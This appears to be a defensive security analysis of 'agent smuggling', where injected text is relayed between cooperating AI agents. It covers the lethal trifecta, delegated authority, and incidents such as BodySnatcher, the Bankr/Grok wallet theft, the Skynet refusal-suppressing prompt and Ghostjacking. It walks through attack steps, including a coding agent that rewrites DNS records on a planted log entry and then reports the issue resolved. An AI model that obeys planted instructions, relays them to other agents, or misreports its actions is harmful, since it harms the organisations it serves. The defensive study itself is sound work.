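If the reader agent worked alone, an attacker would gain little by planting a ticket, because the agent has no confidential data and no way to send any. Outsiders cannot write to the records agent, and the mail agent has nothing confidential to send.

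When agents can send requests to each other, an attacker can use one agent to reach data and tools that only the others can access. For example, an attacker's instruction in a ticket can lead the agent that reads it to ask the records agent for a customer's file. The reader agent can then ask the mail agent to send the file to the attacker.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This combination is usually called the "lethal trifecta", the name Willison gave it.

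Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions that change state without sending data out, such as an agent buying shares on an attacker's instructions, as in Unit 42's session-smuggling test.

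| Agent | Properties from its own tools | Properties within its effective reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A | A, B and C |
| Records | B | B |
| Mail | C | C |

All three agents pass easily when checked one at a time. Every pair passes too, because any two of them have only two properties between them. A reviewer would find the problem only by applying the rule to the whole group. A company could therefore approve every agent, and every connection between two agents, in a system that should not run unsupervised.

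The answers differ because of how Meta defines a session. The rule covers what one agent can do before it restarts with a fresh context window. Each agent in the example has its own context window, so a hand-over looks like a new session. But a fresh window helps only if the attacker's text stays out of it, and the reader agent's request can carry that text in. Meta's examples are all single agents, but its stated aim is to stop an attack from completing the path from A to B to C. Here that path runs through the whole group, so the rule should be applied to the group.

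*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that an arrow in a simple graph can show that one capability leads to another, but not that two capabilities together produce a third. Data theft results from such a combination. A security team therefore has to follow the arrows to list the tools within reach, then check what those tools can do together.

An agent's reach can also grow without anyone changing it. Suppose the reader agent could originally call only the records agent, which gave it properties A and B. If another team later lets the records agent send its reports through the mail agent, the reader agent gains property C. Automatic discovery makes this more likely. A team of 10 agents that can all call one another has 90 arrows, and each agent can reach all of the team's tools.

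*CoSA* (2026) shows a similar effect within a single agent. It tested skills, which are packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a particular job. Agents broke security rules in 5 of 60 requests when they had one skill, and in 41 of 60 when they had a combination. They completed 55 tasks in each condition, so the extra violations were not visible in the completion rate. However, the experiment used selected combinations, and a random set of skills might do much less harm.

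### Agents that have all three properties already

Dividing the work among three narrow agents is more cautious than common practice. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Ninety-eight of them already had the whole trifecta on their own. Even so, connecting such an agent to others may give an attacker more data and more powerful tools.

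The assessment found that the ability to run tools explained 76% of the variation in an agent's "blast radius", the damage a compromised agent could do. The same researchers scored both measures, so part of the link may come from their scoring method. They also found that one platform's scores could differ greatly between builds. A company that relies on a score for the vendor's version may therefore misjudge the build it runs.

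Companies often assemble the trifecta themselves by adding tools. Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, and notes that GitHub's MCP server supplied all three conditions by itself. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a case reported by Snyk Labs, in which an agent used one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files to text. A hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent read a local file through the second server and send it out through the first, although each call looked valid on its own.

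An agent's ways of communicating outside the organisation are particularly easy to overlook. In the ServiceNow ticket attack, the route out was a ticket that the attacker could already open. An approved website can also be a route out. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Mandiant told a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The testers gave the assistant an access token for a GitHub repository that they controlled. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy sensitive internal code there.

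Removing one of the three properties would stop these thefts, but it may also remove the reason for having the agent. In a sponsored article in SC Media, the security company Sophos argues that the agents most in demand read a company's data, understand outside material and take action. It reports that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much. Sophos sells security products, but the trade-off is real, since a help desk agent that can't read tickets is not much use.

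### Whose authority an agent uses

Effective reach lists an agent's tools, but the account those tools run under determines what they can access. An agent usually acts with one of three kinds of authority.

| Authority | What it can open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The invoking user's | Whatever that user can open | Planted text gains more when a senior person starts the job |
| The agent's own service account | The same things, whoever asks | A junior user or an outsider may gain access through the agent |
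| A shared key | Whatever the key permits, for everyone who holds it | Logs may not show which agent or person acted |

Giving agents the authority of the user who started the job did not help in the ServiceNow test, where that user was an administrator. *CAPMAS* (2026) also criticises systems that pass a user's whole identity to their agents, because this gives the agents far more access than the task needs and makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an action.

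Delegation adds what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the transitive delegation problem. After several hand-overs, a system may correctly verify which agent is making a request but lose the link between that request and what the user originally allowed. For example, an agent asked only to summarise a document should not inherit permission to change it.

An agent may also work for several people. Suppose the records agent helps a personnel manager in the morning and the ticket-reading agent in the afternoon. It should not use the manager's permissions for the afternoon's work. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) therefore ties each request to one path through the delegation graph, from the user to the agent making the request, and ignores permissions from unrelated paths. A system that checks only whether the agent has ever received a permission would let it use the manager's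 permissions in the afternoon.

Surveys conflict on how companies manage agents' access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. But SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 3% of organisations acknowledged agents sharing or inheriting credentials from human or service accounts.

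The way the questions were asked probably explains much of the gap. The 3% appears to be the share who chose one of several possible answers. Another 54.5% said they enforced a unique identity for each agent, and 32.2% said they required one but did not enforce it consistently. A company with a mixture of agents could have chosen either of those answers. In the same survey, 47% could not reliably list all their agents, so many companies may not know which credentials their agents use.

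### BodySnatcher

Limits on a user's authority give little protection if an attacker can pose as that user. Costello found this flaw, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), in the channels that connect outside programs and AI agents to ServiceNow.

Two checks should have established who was sending a message. A secret identified the connecting program, and an account-linking step identified the person using it. But ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret, and the linking step accepted an email address without asking for a password or second factor. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator.

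AppOmni considers this a fairly small problem by itself. An attacker could send a misleading request to a human support worker, but could not see the reply. AI agents made the consequences much worse. An internal component would run any active agent for a user with the right permissions, even if the company had never deployed the agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow also supplied every customer with a record-management agent that could create records in any table. Costello posed as an administrator and asked this agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.

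The agent asked for confirmation before each step, as its settings required. Costello could not see these requests because they went to an address he did not control. He waited a few seconds and sent his approval anyway, again posing as the administrator. Asking for confirmation gives little protection when the system has already misidentified the person confirming.

BodySnatcher falls outside the working definition of agent smuggling because the attack didn't need a model to mistake data for an instruction, and no other agent passed on the request. The agent did what an administrator appeared to want. The attack is relevant here because it gave an unauthenticated outsider access to every active agent that the impersonated user could run.

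AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secret and removing the record-management agent. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, covered AppOmni's disclosure in mid-January. AppOmni, which sells protection for these agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. It also reports that nobody had seen the flaw exploited. The vulnerability database GCVE classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the powerful agent well but leaves out the impersonation that gave the attacker access to it.

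### Excessive defaults in Vertex AI

An agent's account can also have more access than the agent's builder realises. Google Cloud's Vertex AI hosts agents for other companies. Each agent runs with an account called a service agent, which Google creates and manages so that the hosting software can use the customer's resources. Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines what this account could reach by default.

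The researchers deployed their own malicious agent, with a tool that requested the account's credentials from an internal Google service. Those credentials let them read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted software images that belonged to Google. This access was hard to infer from the agent's list of tools, so a map that counts only tools can badly understate what an agent can reach.

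The credentials were in principle broad enough to cover Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but by default the account lacked the additional permission needed to open them. Google also told Unit 42 that other controls prevented the account from altering the software images used in production.

Unit 42 did not hijack anyone's agent in its test, although the OECD's incident entry *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (31 March 2026) says the flaw allows attackers to hijack AI agents. To repeat the test, an attacker would need permission to deploy an agent in the customer's project or would have to persuade someone there to deploy one. Planted text might get a legitimate agent to reveal the credentials if that agent could run code, but Unit 42 did not test this.

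In response, Google explained the accounts more clearly in its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own accounts, with only the permissions an agent needs. The security company XM Cyber separately found two ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over powerful service agents in Vertex AI. Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended". As with ServiceNow's agent discovery, customers have to find and change a default that the vendor considers correct.

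### What inspections found

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some of the 76% were probably still in use, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report could be idle for 60 days. Such an agent should run within 180 days, so the 44% is the better estimate of how many agents nobody was using.

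Idle agents kept their credentials and connections, and about a quarter of them would still start if they received an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Among all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, and in some cases anyone who knew the right web address could make the agent run. To control the agent as well as start it, an attacker would need the trigger to accept text that the agent reads, or would have to plant text somewhere else that it reads. The published figures do not show how many triggers accepted such text.

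Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their configurations. Some agents could pass a task to another agent that ran under its own credentials. The first agent's permissions stayed the same, but it received output that the second had produced with different ones. An audit of the first agent's account would miss this access, but a map of its effective reach would include it. Arrakis gives no percentage for agents connected this way.

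The findings come from companies that let Arrakis inspect their systems, and those companies may not be typical. Arrakis also has an interest in alarming results, because it is a start-up building a platform to monitor and govern companies' agents, according to CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed*.

NVIDIA's internal attack-testing team reached compatible conclusions by trying to break into agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, covers six months of tests on "multiple" agents, most of them connected to chat services. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same four failures:

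- Too many people could use the agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code. Sometimes permission to write files was enough, because another program would later run what the agent had written.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read passwords, keys or tokens in plain text.

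These failures can make each other worse. An employee with no special access could ask an agent to reveal a colleague's credentials, then use them without going through the agent. Blocking network connections slowed the testers down, but they could still get some agents to reveal credentials in the chat.

NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how many it broke into, so its findings show which weaknesses are common but not how common they are. Its recommendations for isolating an agent include one of its own products, OpenShell.

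There appears to be no independent count of companies whose agents can call one another. The nearest figure comes from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, which surveyed more than 500 security professionals for a 2026 report. It found that 74% of organisations use AI agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. This includes ordinary automations and agents that work alone, so the share of companies exposed to agent smuggling between their own agents could be much lower.

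## Attacks reported outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, and there are far fewer reports of attacks by criminals. In May 2026, an attacker stole from a wallet run by the trading agent Bankr, very probably by using one AI system to send an order to another. The other reported attacks lack a relay, a second agent or a known victim.

### The Bankr theft

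Bankr is an AI agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency. According to insumermodel's *Why AI Agents Keep Getting Their Crypto Stolen*, a user posts a command on X, and Bankr carries it out from a wallet it has created and linked to the user's account. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, had one too.

On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from Grok's wallet to a stranger. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* values the tokens at roughly $175,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest reconstruction and divides the attack into four steps, some of which are much better supported by evidence than others.

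| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A membership token in Grok's wallet gave the wallet wider transfer rights | Accounts differ on whether the attacker sent the token or found it already there |
| The attacker tagged Grok in a post containing Morse code | Other people's posts describe it, but the original is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it |
| Grok replied in public with the decoded order and tagged Bankr's bot | Posts from the time, supported by the Bankr developer's explanation |
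| Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens | The bot's own announcement and a transaction on a public blockchain |

The transfer is therefore certain, but the evidence for Grok's part in it is mainly in the third row. The best support comes from a Bankr developer who posts as 0xDeployer. The developer said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr's programmers left out this block when they rewrote the agent. The admission was embarrassing, and the missing block would explain the payment only if a reply from Grok had triggered it.

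The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives the same account but adds little independent support because its summary is AI-generated.

The attacker needed Grok to post the order because Bankr let Grok's account control Grok's wallet. If the attacker had posted the order directly, Bankr would presumably have looked for the money in the attacker's own wallet. As in Lisichkin's attack on the bots in Google's repository, the system correctly identified the account that had posted, but not who had caused it to post. The attacker never needed the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorises a payment.

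The attacker was Grok's user and apparently asked it to decode a message, a reasonable request for a chatbot. Unlike the sorting agent in the help-desk example, Grok may not have mistaken anything for an instruction, so training it to distinguish instructions from data might not have helped. The harm came from publishing the answer where Bankr's bot would read it.

It is also debatable whether Grok was acting as an agent. insumermodel argues that Grok was only a chatbot, because it holds no keys and moves no funds, and that Bankr was the agent. Grok did not move the money itself, but its public reply was also an action. It posted the reply from an account with authority over a wallet, and the reply passed the attacker's order to Bankr, which carried it out. The theft fits the working definition if posting a reply counts as using a tool. Even if it doesn't, the theft is the closest match among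 the reported attacks.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the token's community. Some reports called the missing 20% an informal reward for finding a flaw, but a community group, the DRB Task Force, rejected that description. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the group said that the attacker offered to return the money only after its members had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended more on identifying the attacker than on anything in Bankr's design.

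### A second loss at Bankr

About two weeks later, an attacker took money from 14 more Bankr wallets. Bankr halted the affected systems and promised to repay users in full. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts the loss at $170,000 or more and describes another attack through Grok. The blockchain security firm SlowMist found around $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, but it is unclear how much of that came from Bankr.

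The evidence that Grok was involved is much weaker this time. The Merkle attributes the explanation to Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, and reproduces his post of 20 May. In it, Yu quotes a statement that the attack exploited the "trust layer between automated agents" and credits it to a reply from Bankr's own bot. He adds only that the attack seems to have been aimed at Grok and Bankr.

A language model can explain an event fluently without any record of it, so Bankr's bot may have been repeating what people were saying about the earlier theft. Its explanation also fits the facts poorly. A reply from Grok should move money only from Grok's wallet, which leaves the other 14 wallets unexplained. Bankr had said after the first theft that it now had a stronger block on Grok's account. The attacker could have found a way around both limits, but nobody appears to have published the technical evidence,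 so the second loss should not count as a confirmed case of agent smuggling.

### Skynet

In October 2026, Symantec described a hostile agent that looked for other people's AI systems, tried to talk them into helping it and used them to plan attacks. Its operators gave the name "Skynet" to a mode in which it worked without asking permission. (It has no known connection with the malware called Skynet that Check Point Research analysed after someone uploaded a sample in June 2025. That program contained text meant to mislead AI tools that examine malware.)

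Symantec found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and recorded what attackers did. During the summer, the agent's operators sent it their entire working prompt, apparently expecting a real model to carry it out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the prompt defined about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a network of infected machines. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval.

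Much of the prompt was meant to stop the model from refusing. One part described reading passwords and database layouts as ordinary development work. Another gave the model the role of a fictional companion devoted to the operator, for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. The prompt also banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies about code.

A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string. The string contained a script to install and hide software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, probably on servers that handle video from smart cameras. Symantec treats both requests as part of one operation.

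The honeypot carried out neither request, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted a model to do but did not see the agent take over a working system or steal anything. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* goes further, reporting that the criminals "were also able to steal sensitive data", although it notes that Symantec gives no number of victims. The Russian technology site iXBT Live, citing The Register, reports that the researchers have no evidence that the tool has been used in large-scale real attacks.

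The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. The request count covers everyone who probed it, so it does not measure Skynet's activity. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files.

Skynet hijacks models, and the tools used in the attack belong to the attacker. A model without tools is not an agent, so Skynet only resembles the third position in the first section, where an attacker's agent seeks out other agents and tries to take them over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the hijacked model serves as a "reasoning engine", while the operators' own software attacks separate victims. The model's owner loses computing time or money but does not necessarily lose data.

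This is a form of LLMjacking, the theft of access to someone else's AI model. The attacker avoids the bill, stays anonymous and does not risk a ban from the model's provider. It would become agent smuggling if the exposed system had tools and Skynet got it to use them. Skynet's targets included MCP servers, which connect models to tools, so its operators may have wanted to smuggle agents, but Symantec did not observe them doing so.

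Other companies had already caught attackers using exposed models in a similar way. Zenity Labs' honeypots recorded three separate operators doing so between March and May 2026. Two were running automated tools that test whether a system can be broken into. The third was using OpenAI's Codex, with a persona written to suppress refusals, to take websites apart and see how they worked. On 12 June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, in more than 130 countries.

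These companies sell security products, and honeypots attract only people looking for exposed systems. Still, LLMjacking has caused real losses. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud accounts and used up the owners' AI quotas. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and that the worst cases reached $1 million.

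### AI attacks on ordinary software

Google also found an attacker's exposed server, which held data stolen from victims and was running exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents. The system compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced a security fix, worked out what the flaw had been, then wrote and launched an attack. It did not need a person to approve these steps.

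This is stronger evidence of harm than Symantec had, because the stolen data was on the server. The attack still falls outside the definition of agent smuggling, because all the agents worked for the attacker and broke into websites through flaws in ordinary code. The same is true of attacks using ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using it against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August.

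OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without an attacker directing them, and Sharma (2026) notes in *From chatbots to hackers* that nobody had assigned them the company as their ultimate target. Counting every intrusion that involves several AI agents would therefore be misleading, because the total would combine many attacks that better software updates could stop with a few in which an honest agent passed on an instruction it should have ignored.

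### Coding agents that took orders from an outsider

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a package that developers use to build software. The malware was ordinary code, but it instructed AI coding tools already installed on the victims' machines to look for sensitive files.

This attack contains only the second half of the relay. A coding agent used the developer's access to carry out an outsider's instructions, but the instructions came from a conventional program instead of another agent. The agent also gave the attackers less additional access than in the ServiceNow test, because malware running on a developer's computer can usually open the same files as the developer. The attackers could have searched for those files directly, but using the agent saved them from writing a detailed search, and its activity may have looked more normal than an unfamiliar program's.

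Tenet's Agentjacking test went in the opposite direction, from a deceived agent to a malicious package. If an attacker combined the two, planted text would lead one agent to install a package, and the package would then send instructions to other agents on the machine. Criminals tried the second step in the Nx attack.

SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, published on 31 August, describes a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an open AI model. Someone mistook it for a real model and added it to a service that offered free access to models. A genuine coding agent then connected to the honeypot and sent its session history, the output of commands run on the user's files and a list of its tools.

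The researchers ran nothing on the user's machine, so they observed only the exposure of this information. A hostile operator could probably have done much more. An attacker who supplies the model can write the agent's tool calls directly, without tricking the agent into misreading a ticket. The agent's settings might still require the user to approve those calls, but the attacker would also write the explanation the user sees.

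This arrangement involves only one agent unless the attacker puts a second one behind the fake model. But it resembles session smuggling, because a party that the victim chose to contact can read each message and decide what to send next. Unit 42's tests did not cover how a hostile service finds victims. In this case, the user probably chose the model because it was free.

### Counts of planted text

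Planted instructions are easier to count than successful attacks, because researchers can search public web pages and software marketplaces for them. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42 also reported planted instructions on live websites in 2026. The security company ESET's count of malicious skills (add-on packages for agents) grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 in half a year.

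The counts are good evidence that people are trying to deceive agents. They don't show how many agents read the text, obeyed it or passed it on. The 32% increase could also be from a very small number. ESET's fivefold increase may partly reflect more available skills or better detection of bad ones, as well as more attackers.

A malicious skill is closer to a successful attack than a malicious line on a web page, because an agent normally uses a skill only after someone has installed it. The agent may also give an installed skill's instructions more authority than text on a web page. Counts of malicious skills and web pages both exclude text planted in private tickets or emails.

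### Why so few cases may have come to light

Unit 42 had not seen agent session smuggling used in a real attack when it published the technique in October 2025, and no such attack seems to have been publicly reported since. Attackers may still have tried it, because an attack of this kind could easily go unrecorded.

The Bankr theft was unusually visible. Grok's reply was public, the payment was on a public blockchain, and the owners of the token noticed the loss quickly, but the attacker's original post soon disappeared. Inside a company, the same attack might leave only routine entries in each agent's log. As in the ServiceNow test, those entries would look suspicious only when someone read them together.

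Few companies log the messages between their agents, and nearly half of the companies in the SecureWorld survey could not reliably list their agents. A company like that might find that a customer's file had leaked and blame a stolen password or a careless employee.

AI activity can be hard to recognise even when every attempt is recorded. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that collected 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, only 8 of which seemed to come from AI agents. To find them, the researchers had to plant instructions that a language model might follow and measure how quickly each visitor responded. In an ordinary server log, those 8 would not have stood out from the millions of other attempts. A smuggled request could be even harder to recognise, because it comes from one of the company's own agents, which is supposed to send requests.

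An example with invented numbers shows how many attacks could go unreported. Suppose companies notice 20% of agent-smuggling attacks, trace 20% of those to a message between agents, and publish 10% of the cases they trace. Only 0.4% of attacks would then become public (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). If 100 attacks took place, the chance of seeing no public report would be about 67% (0.996¹⁰⁰). It would take roughly 750 attacks to bring that chance below 5%.

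There are also reasons to think the true number is low. Security vendors would be eager to announce a confirmed case, so the 10% estimate for publication may be too low. Attackers also have easier methods. Google's analysts say that even AI-driven intrusions rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has little reason to work out which of a company's agents can call which others.

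## How agent smuggling differs from breaking through the perimeter

A company's perimeter is the boundary between its own computers and the internet. Most intruders first have to cross it, usually with a stolen password or through a flaw in internet-facing software. An attacker who uses agent smuggling can skip that step, because the company already lets outside text reach its agents.

Companies commonly watch for intruders with three kinds of tool. A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to rules, and a web application firewall does the same for requests to a website. An endpoint monitor tracks what programs do on laptops and servers and can stop them. An access log records which account opened or changed something, and when.

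### The two attacks side by side

| Stage | Conventional intrusion | Agent smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A stolen password or a software flaw | Text in a channel open to outsiders, or a hostile agent the company connects to |
| Execution | Malware or the attacker's own commands run on a machine | A model treats the attacker's text as part of its task and calls a tool |
| Gaining privileges | The attacker takes over an account with more rights | An agent with better tools or wider access does the work |
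| Moving to other systems | The attacker logs in to one machine from another | One agent hands a task to another |
| Remote control | Malware contacts the attacker's server for orders | Often none, though a hostile agent can send new requests during a session |
| Removing data | The attacker uploads files to an outside server | An agent puts the data in an email, a web request or a record the attacker can open |
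| Traces left | Malicious files, odd logins and unfamiliar connections | The planted text, and routine-looking actions by approved agents |

If the company in the first section's help-desk example ran both agents on its own servers, its tools would probably record the following.

| Stage | Firewall | Endpoint monitor | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A visitor using the public ticket form | Nothing | A new ticket |
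| Execution | A connection to the AI provider, as for every task | The sorting agent's program running as usual | The sorting agent reading the ticket |
| Gaining privileges | Nothing | No program gaining new rights | No change to any account |
| Moving to other systems | At most, a connection between two approved services | A second approved program starting a task | The second agent opening another customer's ticket |
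| Remote control | No connection to the attacker | Nothing | Nothing |
| Removing data | Email leaving through the company's mail server | An approved program sending email | A message to an outside address |

The company has its best chance of noticing the attack in the last row, because the attacker's address appears there. But a help desk emails outsiders all day, so the address would stand out only if someone compared it with that of the customer whose data the message contained.

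A conventional intruder would probably leave clearer signs than an attacker who uses agent smuggling. The firewall might record a connection to an unfamiliar server, the endpoint monitor might detect an unknown program reading saved passwords, and the access log might show an account opening systems it had never used.

The company would see even less if a software supplier hosted the agents. Two agents on one platform can pass tasks to each other inside the supplier's systems, where the company has no firewall or endpoint monitor. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) warns that agents running inside such platforms can evade inspection at a company's network gateway. The company would then depend on whatever logs the supplier provides.

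Coding agents are easier to observe because they often run on a developer's own computer. In Tenet's Agentjacking test, a deceived agent downloaded and ran a package. A malicious package would be ordinary malware once it ran, and an endpoint monitor could catch it.

### The promptware kill chain

Security teams call an ordered list of intrusion stages a kill chain, a term that the defence company Lockheed Martin applied to hacking in 2011. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi adapt the idea to attacks that work through a language model's input, which they call promptware. Their version has seven stages:

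1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for data, tools and other agents within its reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in memory or stored data.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
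7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, sends money or runs the attacker's code.

Brodt and colleagues applied this list to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 crossed four or more stages. In the introduction, they say at least 15, which matches their figure for 2025 and early 2026 alone, and the counts in their results table add up to 22. No attack crossed more than five stages.

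The four-stage threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because 33 of the 36 attacks include initial access, privilege escalation and an action on objective, so an attack usually needs only one more stage to qualify. EchoLeak qualifies because the attacker's email stayed in a mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, which the paper counts as persistence. Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, so the count shows what attacks can do but is weak evidence of how often criminals carry them out. Nassi helped create three of the nine attacks that reached five stages.

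The comparison with a conventional intrusion holds reasonably well for entry, persistence and the final action. It is weaker in between.

In a conventional attack, gaining privilege means gaining rights that an account did not have before. In promptware, it means bypassing the safeguards that stop the model from using the account's existing rights for a forbidden purpose. Many smuggled requests don't need this stage because they look like ordinary work. When a second agent brings greater access, as in Lisichkin's attack on Google's repository, the attacker gains it through what the paper calls lateral movement.

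Reconnaissance can also come later. A conventional attacker studies the target before entering, while promptware can get the model to explore it from inside. Few of the attacks did this, since an attacker who already knows the product can write the steps in advance.

Remote control through prompts is rarer still, appearing in only two of the 36 examples. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep checking a public GitHub page for new orders. The other example was Reprompt, published in January 2026, in which Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from an attacker's server. In other cases, planted text led an agent to run code, and conventional malware then handled the remote control. Defenders can look for that malware's connections as they already do.

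Brodt and colleagues found lateral movement in 11 of the 36 attacks, but their definition is broader than agent smuggling. It also covers an assistant that uses its permissions to open another program on the same device, so at most 11 of the attacks involved one agent passing instructions to another.

### Ghostjacking

Tenet Security presented a set of attacks called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2026. In the best known of them, a firewall does its job and still delivers the attacker's text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describe how it works:

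1. The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's web application firewall is certain to block. A part of the request that the sender controls contains text resembling a security scanner's finding.
2. The firewall blocks the request and copies its text into a log.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent reads the log and treats the false finding as a problem to fix.
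5. It changes the company's DNS records, which direct visitors and email to the right servers, so that they point to the attacker's domain.
6. It reports the issue as resolved.

The attacker never gets a request through the firewall. The agent makes the change from inside, using access that the company gave it.

Tenet reported that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the test used Cloudflare's recommended set-up. The press reports do not give the number of attempts, but if Tenet made only ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

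The agent also needs permission to read the firewall's log and to change DNS records. In Tenet's demonstration with another coding agent, Cursor, one MCP connection let the agent read and another let it write. An agent that could only read the log might have given the analyst bad advice, but it could not have moved the domain.

This requirement greatly reduces the number of exposed companies. Tenet found 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but that figure seems to come from the share that use the products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog).

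The attack on Datadog, a monitoring service, was closer to Agentjacking. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on the web and showed that an attacker could use one to file a fake urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's code, which stole cloud credentials.

Only the attack on Sentry used two of the victim's agents. Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses error reports. When a developer's coding agent queries Sentry about an error, Seer reads the attacker's fake report and adopts its proposed fix. The coding agent then receives Seer's analysis as Sentry's own conclusion and runs the attacker's package.

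The attack through Seer fits the working definition of agent smuggling, while the Cloudflare and Datadog attacks are confused-deputy cases with a single agent. The second agent gets the attacker's request from a source it trusts, as in the ServiceNow relay. Here the source is a named product that the company pays for. Tenet aptly calls this vouching, but the nine-in-ten figure comes from the Cloudflare attack. No one has published figures on whether Seer's endorsement makes a coding agent more likely to comply.

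Tenet told all three platform companies about the attacks in June, and their replies are known only through Tenet. It said the companies had fixed what they could before the talk and had acknowledged that they could not close the underlying gap at their end. This is consistent with Sentry's reply to the earlier Agentjacking report. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, which could have let data out of a protected environment.

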